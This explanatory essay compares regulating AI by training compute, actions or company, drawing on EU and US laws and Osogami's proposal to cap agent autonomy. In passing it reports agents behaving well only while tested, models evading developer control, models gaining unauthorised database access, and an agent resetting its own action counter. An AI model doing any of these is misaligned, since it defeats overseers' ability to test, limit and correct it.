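# Regulating AI systems by their actions, their configurations or their training compute

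## What a rule on AI can attach to

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or calling other software, with limited human direction. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have written rules for the most capable AI models, which these agents run on. Each rule needs a criterion for what it applies to, and most of the early ones use the amount of computation a developer used to train the model. Critics have proposed basing rules instead on the actions an agent takes, the harm it does, the way its developer built it, or the company behind it. The choice largely determines how easily an authority can enforce the rule, how well the rule singles out dangerous systems, and which risks it covers.

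### From configuration to effect

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025), a position paper from IBM Research in Tokyo, describes how a developer's choices lead to an AI agent's actions. The developer starts with a configuration, which consists of the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training), the training data, the neural network's architecture and the other settings of the training algorithm. Training turns this configuration into an agent. The agent receives an input, such as a prompt, and produces an action, such as a document or a command to an external tool. The action changes something in the world, and the agent perceives part of the result, which affects its next action. The paper writes the agent as G = f(C), a function of the configuration C. Each action is a random draw from a probability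 distribution that depends on G and the current input, so the same agent can act differently when given the same input twice.

Suppose a firm's bookkeeping agent reads a forged invoice and pays a fraudster. A rule could attach to any link in the chain from the agent's configuration to the effects of its actions. A threshold on training compute attaches to one component of the configuration, which the developer knew before the agent read any invoices. Rules about how developers build systems attach to the rest of the configuration and to the internal state that training produces. A capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, attaches to the finished agent. Osogami's proposal to cap how many steps an agent may take before a human intervenes attaches to the actions, while a ban on fraud attaches to an action together with its effect. Entity-based rules attach to the company, which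 is outside this chain. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a rule for any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Any rule at an early link relies on assumptions about the later ones. Osogami explains that a regulator setting a compute threshold might accept models trained with up to 10^25 operations, whatever their data, architecture or training method, if experience shows that models trained with up to 10^24 carry very little risk. This inference is reasonable while models share one basic design and differ mostly in size, but it fails once a new technique produces the same abilities with much less computation.

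Osogami concludes that regulators should shift to regulating actions, since only actions affect the world. This argument proves less than it seems to, because effects are even closer to the harm. Osogami does not propose regulating effects, since nobody can define or observe the full state of an open-ended environment. Defenders of compute thresholds use similar reasoning to stop earlier, at the training run, because they consider it the last thing a regulator can reliably observe. Both sides accept a proxy for harm, but they disagree about which proxy a regulator can observe and how much it loses by relying on that proxy.

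The middle of the chain is also hard to measure. In an appendix, Osogami considers approving a new agent if its outputs stay close to those of an older agent with a good record. A regulator would have to compare the two agents on every possible input, and there may be infinitely many. Comparing them on average would be feasible, but an average can hide the rare catastrophic response that matters here.

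### Trigger, duty and enforcement

People who argue about "regulating compute" often fail to distinguish between parts of a rule that can vary separately. The trigger is the fact that brings a system or company under the rule. The duty is what the covered party must do. Enforcement is how an authority finds a breach and stops or punishes it.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has a trigger based on a model's configuration, but its purpose is to prevent dangerous actions. It applies to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Its duties have little to do with computation. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) lists transparency, reports of critical safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The state's Attorney General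 enforces these duties through civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, or that evades the control of its developer or user.

In the European Union, the parts of the rule took effect on different dates. The AI Act's trigger and duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but for the first year providers could not be fined under them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give 2 August 2026 as the start of its enforcement powers. These let the Commission demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce a risk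 or recall a model, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A rule can also combine a model-based trigger with company-wide obligations. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a statute that would cover any developer with at least one model trained using more than 10^26 operations. It would regulate the whole company, including matters that can't be inferred from any model's properties, such as its defences against sabotage by its own staff. They would prefer the trigger to be based on the company too, but they call the hybrid a sensible intermediate step.

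A common complaint is that computation is a crude measure of danger, but how serious this is depends on the duty that crossing a threshold triggers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that the measure is crude and argue that thresholds should serve only as a first filter, identifying models that need closer examination to decide which precautions the developer must take. If a company that crosses the threshold must only notify an office and run some tests, a false alarm imposes little burden, but if it faces a licence requirement or a ban, the burden is heavy and the complaint is serious.

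On enforcement, LawAI suggests that legislators ask whether anyone can observe compliance, whether an agency has the authority, expertise and budget to act, and whether the consequences are large enough to deter violations. It also cites research on punishment generally, which finds that the certainty of getting caught deters far more than the severity of the penalty. A large maximum fine is therefore weak evidence that a rule will deter violations.

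### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. This total is easily confused, even in careful work, with a computer's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Ball and Ramakrishnan, for example, describe a 2024 California bill's threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", though the threshold is a total. In an example from Heim and Koessler, an Nvidia A100 chip has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, so it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

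For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain where the six comes from in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. (Heim and Koessler's paper has the same main title.) To process one token, the model makes a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. This takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per token.

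Take Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's 10^26, so the model is above the first threshold and below the second.

Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the same formula, which implies a slightly higher token count of about 15.6 trillion. Their detailed count, which includes the extra work of handling very long texts, is 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not move Llama across either threshold, but it could easily do so for a model whose true figure was 1.1 × 10^25.

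For "mixture-of-experts" models, which activate only part of the network for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters. A developer can also calculate compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved in practice. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. At 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed 50% utilisation, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The two methods' results can differ by up to a factor of two, but they use different records, so an inspector can check one against the other.

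Deciding which operations to count towards training compute is harder than adding them up. The Commission counts all computation that contributes to the model's abilities, including the generation of private synthetic data (training text generated by another model). If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The Commission does not count safety testing, failed experiments or the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. A developer can therefore transfer much of what a large model learned to a small one and declare only the small model's training. California counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

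Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the compute used in the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and, in the largest ordinary case they knew of, about 14%. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates of 10 to 20% for everything after the main run, and said many observers expected that share to rise. If it does, whether a rule covers a model will more often depend on whether the rule counts this later compute.

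### Inference compute and the software around the model

Training compute is fixed when training ends. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses each time it answers or acts, and whoever runs the model can increase or decrease it. Inference has no backward pass, so each token takes about two operations per parameter. For Llama 3.1 405B that is roughly 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or about 8 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

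A user who wants a better answer can generate a hundred and have a program pick the best, a method called best-of-N sampling. This raises the compute used to 8 × 10^16 FLOP, still a tiny fraction of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used in training. Other methods have the model reason at length before it answers, or explore a branching tree of possible next steps and spend most effort on the promising branches. None of these methods changes the model's training compute.

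OpenAI made this approach prominent in September 2024 with o1, which it had trained to reason before responding. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that the same model does better on many tasks when it gets more time to think. o1-mini, a much smaller version, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, and they think its training almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's 2024 bill.

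An agent's ability also depends on the software around its model, which engineers call scaffolding. A controller program can break a task into subtasks, hand each one to the model and combine the results. It can also give the model a web browser, a place to run code and a store of notes from earlier work. An agent that can move money may therefore use the same model as one that can only write text. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise ability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The conversion is rough, but a fivefold gain would give Llama 3.1 405B the ability of a model trained with about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, well over California's threshold, with little or no change in its official compute count.

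The obvious repair is to count inference compute as well. Osogami gives four reasons why this would not be enough:

- Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute, and the relation varies with the task and the model.
- Several parties can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing of one another, and the chance that one run finds a dangerous shortcut rises with the number of runs.
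- It is often unclear where a single run begins and ends, because an agent can store results and reuse them later.
- An agent that keeps learning can work out a solution slowly once and then train itself to reproduce it in one cheap step.

These are real obstacles, but some of them also apply to Osogami's alternative. Accidental collaboration between agents is just as hard to handle with a rule that counts actions, and Osogami says he has no solution for that case. Erben and colleagues leave out inference compute for a different reason: the people who deploy a model decide how much inference compute to use, and the European threshold applies to developers.

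### Enforceability, precision and coverage

Two useful measures for comparing these rules are enforceability (whether an authority can detect and stop breaches) and precision (whether a rule singles out dangerous systems). Export licences for AI chips do well on enforceability because chips are physical goods and officials can check whether a shipment crossed a border. They do badly on precision because, as LawAI points out, they hold back medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons development.

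A ban on using an agent to break into other people's computers is precise, since it leaves every harmless use alone. But somebody has to notice the intrusion and trace it to a person within reach of a court. LawAI's primer lists foreign adversaries, anonymous culprits and autonomous systems among the cases where ordinary legal enforcement is difficult. In general, according to the primer, rules that apply close to the user can be more precise than rules that apply early in the supply chain, but they need far more monitoring.

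A rule's coverage is the range of risks it reaches. Texas's HB 1709, a bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025, had broad coverage but poor precision. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect a person's access to jobs, banking, insurance, health care and much else. Ball and Ramakrishnan read it to mean that a small business advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. They are critics of such bills and chose an unflattering case, but the text does seem to allow their reading.

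A rule can cover millions of activities and still miss an important risk. Duties on the use of AI do little about a model that learns to deceive its developer during training, before it has any users. SB 53 has a different gap, which California's legislators acknowledged in the law. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

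## The case for training compute as the trigger

Heim and Koessler, who give the fullest defence of compute thresholds, want to use training compute only as a first filter. A regulator can't examine every new model closely, so it needs a way to pick out the few that deserve the effort before anyone knows what they can do. Defenders of compute thresholds rarely argue that training compute measures danger.

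### A filter for choosing which models to test

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an October 2024 essay in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, makes the argument most plainly. It concerns "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models lack today but may soon acquire, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. A government can ask developers to test for such abilities, but testing is slow and expensive, and most models have no chance of failing. In 2024 the most capable language models were consistently the ones with the most training compute. The essay therefore proposes that developers test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous abilities, and that the government restrict a model only if the results justify it.

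The essay proposes a threshold above the training compute of the current generation of models and below that of the next. If the next generation proves harmless, the threshold goes up. This suited a period when models came in waves, with GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 having roughly equal abilities and similar training compute. The proposal depends on the largest models acquiring dangerous abilities first, which is much less certain now than it was in 2024. Some of the anticipated risks have also arrived. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

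*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a 2025 law journal article that the Institute for Law & AI also published, gives a reason to examine every new largest model even if tests on the previous one found nothing. As training compute grows, a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly, but its success at a particular task can jump. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when scores rose sharply. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady progress. The article replies that all-or-nothing scoring is often the right kind, since what matters about a self-driving car, for example, is how often it crashes. That is a fair reply, but if the underlying progress is steady, a developer with a finer measure could see a dangerous ability coming, which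 would weaken the case for testing every large model.

Several alternatives to training compute can't be measured before a model is trained. The number of users and a model's "demonstrated impact", two alternatives that the Transformer essay considers, are unknown until after release, and a capability evaluation needs a model to evaluate. Heim and Koessler concede that risk estimates, capability evaluations and "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) all track risk more closely than raw compute does, but they argue that these are much harder to measure and therefore unsuitable as a first filter. They would even accept precautions based on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them if testing shows they were unnecessary.

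The reply that compute is "only a filter" answers the complaint about overregulation much better than the complaint about missed models. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, further tests clear it and the developer loses some time and money. But nobody tests a dangerous model that stays below the threshold. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could be dangerous, and they expect other laws to deal with part of that problem.

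### Counting in advance and checking from outside

A developer can work out its training compute before it starts. Take California's threshold of 10^26 operations and the figures for Nvidia's H100 chip in the European Commission's worked example, 989 trillion operations per second at 50% utilisation:

10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.5) ≈ 2 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 56 million chip-hours

That would occupy 20,000 chips for almost four months and, at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, cost about $112 million. A company that reserves so many chips does so deliberately and knows well in advance that the law will apply to it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes use of this. Its definition of a "frontier developer" includes a person who has only "initiated the training" of a frontier model and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. A capability-based law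 could not cover a company so early.

Outsiders can check the figure too. A cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer rented and for how long without seeing the customer's code or data. Heim and Koessler count this among the main attractions of compute. But if a developer owns its data centres, no cloud company can confirm its usage. Rental records also don't show what the chips were doing. Across all its users, a popular model can use several orders of magnitude more compute to answer questions than it took to train, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Heavy chip use may therefore come from a successful product rather than a large training run, and an inspector would need the developer's own job records to tell which.

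Heim and Koessler argue that evasion puts a company at a disadvantage, because cutting compute to stay under the threshold produces a weaker model, which is usually a less dangerous one. They note that this holds only for a given architecture and training algorithm. They regard better algorithms as gradual progress rather than circumvention, but gradual changes add up. The law journal article cites estimates that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 6 × 10^24 in three years.

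Hiding a large training run outright is harder. Transformer calls it implausible that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and also lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. This is persuasive for a company with offices and bank accounts where the law applies, but less so for one beyond the reach of the government's courts.

A high compute threshold also leaves small developers alone, because large training runs are expensive. Transformer argues that measuring danger directly, as some critics prefer, would require testing every new model, which only the largest companies could afford. But a threshold has to rise as training runs grow if it is to keep affecting only a few companies. *AI's Frontier Is Moving* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that xAI's Grok 3 became the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations in February 2025. The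 research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold could then cover many developers it was never meant to regulate.

### The thresholds in law

The figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to define better technical conditions, and 10^26 was to apply until then. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model had crossed 10^26 at the end of 2024, though about 20 appeared to have crossed the European threshold of 10^25. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

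California's SB 1047 also used the threshold of 10^26 operations, combined with a training cost above $100 million, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he asked whether the threshold should depend on cost and computation, or whether the state should evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors." Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but no training cost test.

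New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. According to Maldonado, the first version had a $100 million cost floor and expressly covered distilled models (smaller models that learn from a larger one's outputs), and the amendments of March 2026 replaced both with California's language. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amendments, repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. The table's dates for New York come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and those for Illinois come from the Assembly's text and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

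U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state laws and finds the same threshold. The draft's provisions on frontier models then became a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since its referral to two House committees that day. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

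| Law | Compute trigger | Other conditions | Who can change the threshold | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | None on company size | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP, which creates a presumption of systemic risk | Provider can rebut the presumption; Commission can also designate other models | Commission, by delegated act | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
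| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Stricter duties above $500 million annual revenue | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Same $500 million tier; exempts academic research at accredited universities | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state office from 2028 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
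| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Same $500 million tier | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency from 2029 | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | More than 10^26 operations | Developer's revenue must exceed $50 million | Congress, with yearly federal advice from 2028 | Frontier provisions moved to the FRONTIER Act |
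| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than 10^26 operations | Stricter duties depend on revenue and AI spending | Commerce Department official, upwards only | In committee |

The European threshold differs from the American ones in function as well as size. The AI Act's test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and crossing 10^25 only creates a presumption that it does. A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which lets it include models that the threshold misses. California has nothing similar, since SB 53 encourages developers to report safety incidents involving models below its threshold but doesn't require them to.

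California's law also departs from the defenders' two-stage scheme, in which the government tests models above a compute threshold and restricts those that fail. It has the first stage, but the company largely runs the second. A large developer must write a plan in which it defines its own thresholds for dangerous abilities and explains how it will respond if a model reaches them. The state can fine a developer that breaks its plan. Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party, but this still falls far short of government testing and restrictions.

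Heim and Koessler list reasons both to lower and to raise the threshold over time. Better algorithms put a given ability within reach of smaller training runs, which is a reason to lower it. The reasons to raise it are that regulators may learn that models of a given size are safe, and that cheaper compute will bring more small companies under the rule. The FRONTIER Act requires a Commerce Department official to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account. But the official may only raise it. If better algorithms made a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the official would be required to cover it but could not lower the threshold to do so.

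California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Heim and Koessler claim similar advantages for compute. A replacement based on capability evaluations would therefore start at a disadvantage, even if it identified dangerous models well.

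### Distillation and synthetic data

All these laws need a rule for which operations to count, and some ways of building a model add a lot of ability through operations that the rule leaves out. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, expanding a small model into a larger one, and using a lot of inference compute. Only some of these are tricks to avoid regulation, and developers use most of them anyway because they save money.

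Distillation is the clearest case of reuse. Engineers call the larger model the teacher and the smaller one the student. Suppose a company has Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens of text, and then trains a student with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens that include the teacher's:

- training the student: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- generating the teacher's text: 2 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP

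The European Commission's guidelines count both, for a total of about 7.1 × 10^24, which is under the European threshold. They do not count the roughly 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta used to train the teacher. The American texts don't mention synthetic data, so it is unclear whether even generating the text would count there.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators assume reuse saves up to about ten times the compute. With the full adjustment, the student in the example would count as 7.1 × 10^25 operations, well over the European threshold but still under the American one. But tenfold is only the upper limit. A student that learned almost everything from its teacher would need a different multiplier from one that saw a few thousand of its teacher's answers, and there is no agreed way to choose between them.

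No law in the table has such a multiplier. The first version of New York's RAISE Act used a simpler fix by naming distilled models directly. The legislature removed that provision when it adopted California's wording so that the two states' laws would match, which left a gap that the earlier text had at least partly closed.

Expansion, in which a developer trains a small model, adds parameters to it and continues training, raises a similar difficulty. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. If the whole process took 5 × 10^25 operations, training from scratch would take between about 6 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^26, a range that includes the American threshold. The state laws would probably count operations from both steps, since they include "other material modifications" to an earlier model, but none adjusts for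 the saving.

### Fine-tuning someone else's model

The 2023 executive order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward its compute threshold, so a developer could have stopped training just below the threshold and fine-tuned the model afterwards to improve it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning begins to raise a language model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. They recommend counting fine-tuning when it exceeds 15% of that compute.

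The newer laws go further. California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act all count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from the first operation, as does the European Union. Heim and Koessler had advised against this. They argued that fine-tuning usually adds little compute, that the research linking compute to performance covers only the main training run, and that fine-tuning is impractical to measure because many companies may fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

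Their practical objection is strongest when different companies train the same model. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The resulting model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model in California. But it may have no frontier developer, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer by how much compute "the person has used", and each company used less than the threshold. On that reading, neither company has to comply with the law, even though it covers the model.

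The counting rule supports a different reading, because the total "shall include" the original training run. That reading covers the second company, but also a startup that spends a few thousand dollars adapting somebody else's very large model. Neither reading gives a good result, though the narrower one seems more likely to prevail, since the legislature's stated aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" suggests that it did not intend to cover such startups.

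Lawmakers have drafted better rules for modified models. Under SB 1047's separate threshold for fine-tuning, a company that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have been responsible for a new covered model. The European Commission's guidelines, as a rule of thumb, treat the modifier as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The startup would not be responsible for a new model under either rule. The Commission's threshold also scales with the size of the original model, unlike SB 1047's fixed number.

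### Restarted runs and models that keep learning

Large training runs often stop and restart, which the laws barely address. If a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, saves it, and months later continues from the saved copy with another 6 × 10^25, California's counting rule should apply to the total of 1.2 × 10^26, because the second run modifies a preceding model, whatever the company calls the result.

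If a company discards its first training run and starts again, only the second run would normally count. Most estimates of training compute cover only the final run, and the Commission excludes failed experiments. This makes sense when the discarded run contributes nothing to the finished model, but not when the company keeps part of it, for instance by using the abandoned model to teach the new one. The compute used to train the abandoned model then contributes to the new model without being counted, as in distillation.

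A model that keeps learning after release causes a deeper problem, because its training never ends. Suppose a model has used 9 × 10^25 operations at launch and then learns from its users' work at a rate of 10^24 a month. California's SB 53 counts the compute used in every material modification, no matter how long after release, so if these updates are material, the model would cross the 10^26 threshold after about ten months, when it might already have millions of users. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one, but a model that is updated continuously may have no such release. SB 53 also asks large developers to write their own criteria for when a modification is substantial, so the company itself would decide when its updates require a new report.

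The European texts differ on whether to count compute a model uses to learn after deployment. Recital 111 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage, refers to activities meant to enhance a model "prior to deployment", which would exclude it. The Commission's guidelines count all computation that contributes to the model's abilities, which would include it. Pistillo and Villalobos don't discuss continual learning. A workable fix would probably require developers to report the running total on fixed dates, say once a quarter.

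### Repairs that count more than training

Inference compute poses the biggest problem for the definition. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can make up for about 100 times less training compute. On those figures, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26. They recommend that regulators take inference into account, but no law in the table does. A rule that did would lose much of what makes compute attractive as a trigger, because a developer cannot know before training how much inference compute its customers will use. The conversion rates are also uncertain, because Pistillo and Villalobos say their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure compute savings.

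Another option is to add a clause covering equivalent models instead of adjusting the compute count. An early draft of SB 1047 covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Transformer calls clauses of this kind "a bit of a fudge" but says a fast-moving industry sometimes needs one. The SB 1047 clause would have covered distilled and expanded models without any multipliers. But it would also have required developers near the threshold to measure their models' capabilities before they knew whether the law applied, which a compute threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

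## The case for limiting how far an agent acts without a human

Osogami proposes a cap on how many actions an agent may take in a row. An agent that reached its cap would have to stop until a person reviewed its work or took over. The cap would apply regardless of the model's training compute, so it would also cover an agent that gets most of its ability from inference compute.

One argument for limiting how far an agent acts without a human is that an agent far better than people at planning over long periods could cause human extinction or some other irreversible global catastrophe. Nobody can test such an agent safely, because a real-world trial could do irreversible harm, and in a simulation the agent may recognise the test and behave well until its release.

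### From single actions to long sequences

The argument begins with the action space, the set of actions an agent can take. The developer chooses these actions, which typically include writing a document, searching the web and calling an outside program. The developer can examine each action and leave out any that is dangerous by itself. Osogami wants regulators to prohibit any agent that has access to an extreme action, such as launching a nuclear weapon.

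A few harmless actions in a row add little risk, but he argues that nobody can say the same of thousands or millions of actions that an agent has chosen to reach a goal. Each action can change the world slightly, until an ordinary next step does great damage. For example, a bookkeeping agent could empty a firm's account through routine steps, such as adding a supplier, changing the supplier's bank details, splitting a large invoice into small ones and approving them all.

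Researchers who study safe agents usually judge an action together with the state of the world when the agent takes it. Deleting a file, for example, is harmless only if a backup exists. Some researchers have designed "impact measures", which penalise an agent for side effects such as making it impossible to return to an earlier state. These work in simple simulated worlds where a program can observe everything. Nobody can observe everything on the open internet, and nobody knows which parts of the state would give warning of a catastrophe.

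Osogami therefore leaves the state out. The outcome of T actions depends on the actions and on the agent's starting state. Since a regulator can't observe the starting state, it should accept only sequences that are safe from any starting state. He admits that this may sound overly conservative, but replies that the starting state may matter little in practice. In an "ergodic" process its influence fades with time, as shuffling a pack of cards erases the original order. He concedes that real environments are not generally ergodic. This is a large concession because an ergodic process can always return to any state it has left, so it can't contain an irreversible catastrophe, the only kind of harm the rule is meant to prevent.

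An agent that met the requirement would also never need a human. The March 2025 version of the paper requires evidence that sequences are safe "regardless of the initial state". If any 1,000 actions were safe from every acceptable starting state and ended in another acceptable state, the agent could safely take 1,000 more from there, and so on without limit. A later appendix avoids this by considering only starting states that normally occur without the agent. But the human at the end of each sequence must then check that the agent has left the world in a state that could have occurred without it, a demanding task that takes more than clicking "continue".

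### What a developer would submit

Under the proposal, a developer would give the regulator a description of the action space, a proposed autonomy limit and evidence that the agent is safe up to that limit. For the bookkeeping agent, the action space might be reading invoices, updating the ledger and drafting payments. The limit might be 200 actions, and the evidence might be the records of many earlier runs of up to 199 actions.

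The regulator can extend the limit gradually. The developer runs the agent at its approved limit for a set period, and if nothing goes wrong, the regulator treats that limit as well established and allows a slightly longer one. Osogami suggests that developers could do this jointly, so that each benefits from the others' records.

A program that sits between the agent and its tools can enforce the cap. It passes on each command, adds one to a count, and at the limit refuses further commands until a person responds. Some products already have an autonomy limit of one. Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks its user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). An agent that can edit the software it runs on can reset the count, so the counting program must run where the agent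 can't change it. Osogami lists how to make agents stop at the limit among his open questions.

Another reason the cap is harder to enforce than a compute threshold is that it applies to everyone who runs an agent, not only to the few companies that can afford a very large training run. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can write a controller program with no counter in it, and a regulator would probably not notice.

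### The formal version

Osogami also states the proposal mathematically, in a form that covers compute thresholds too. Let z stand for whatever the rule judges: a configuration, an agent or an action sequence. Suppose there is a function g that measures risk, so that z is acceptable when g(z) ≤ 0 and unacceptable otherwise. Nobody knows what g looks like. To get anywhere, the regulator needs a distance d between any two cases, and has to assume that risk never changes faster than distance:

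|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ d(z, z′)

Next, the regulator needs a set of cases that it knows are safe with some margin ε to spare, so that g(z₀) ≤ −ε for each case z₀ in the set. Any new case z within distance ε of one of them is then acceptable, because

g(z) ≤ g(z₀) + d(z, z₀) ≤ −ε + ε = 0

A policy therefore consists of a safe set, a distance d and a margin ε. A compute threshold that accepts 10^25 operations because of a good record up to 10^24 fits this form if d is the difference between the base-10 logarithms of two models' compute and ε is 1. The paper's example of an autonomy limit uses all sequences of up to 1,000 actions as the safe set, the difference in length as d and 1 as ε, so it allows sequences of up to 1,001 actions.

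To approve 1,001 actions, a regulator must believe that every sequence of 1,000 has a risk of −1 or lower. It then follows only that the risk at 1,001 is no higher than 0, which leaves no margin. To approve 1,002, the regulator needs fresh evidence that the risk at 1,001 is also −1 or lower. Moving from 1,000 actions to a million this way would take 999,000 rounds, or more than 2,700 years at one round a day.

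If a regulator instead measured length on a logarithmic scale, as in the compute example, the same margin of 1 would extend the limit from 1,000 actions to 10,000. So the autonomy limit looks much more cautious than the compute threshold mainly because the paper measures the two on different scales. Osogami correctly points out that rescaling d can turn any limit on how fast risk changes into a limit of 1, but the choice of units then hides the hardest question, which is how much risk one more action can add.

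### Sequences of equal length

If distance is only the difference in length, any two sequences of 1,000 actions are at distance zero, and the assumption implies that they carry the same risk. Sending 1,000 meeting reminders would then be as dangerous as taking 1,000 steps to break into a hospital's records. Osogami finds this same flaw in compute thresholds, which treat all models trained with the same amount of compute alike.

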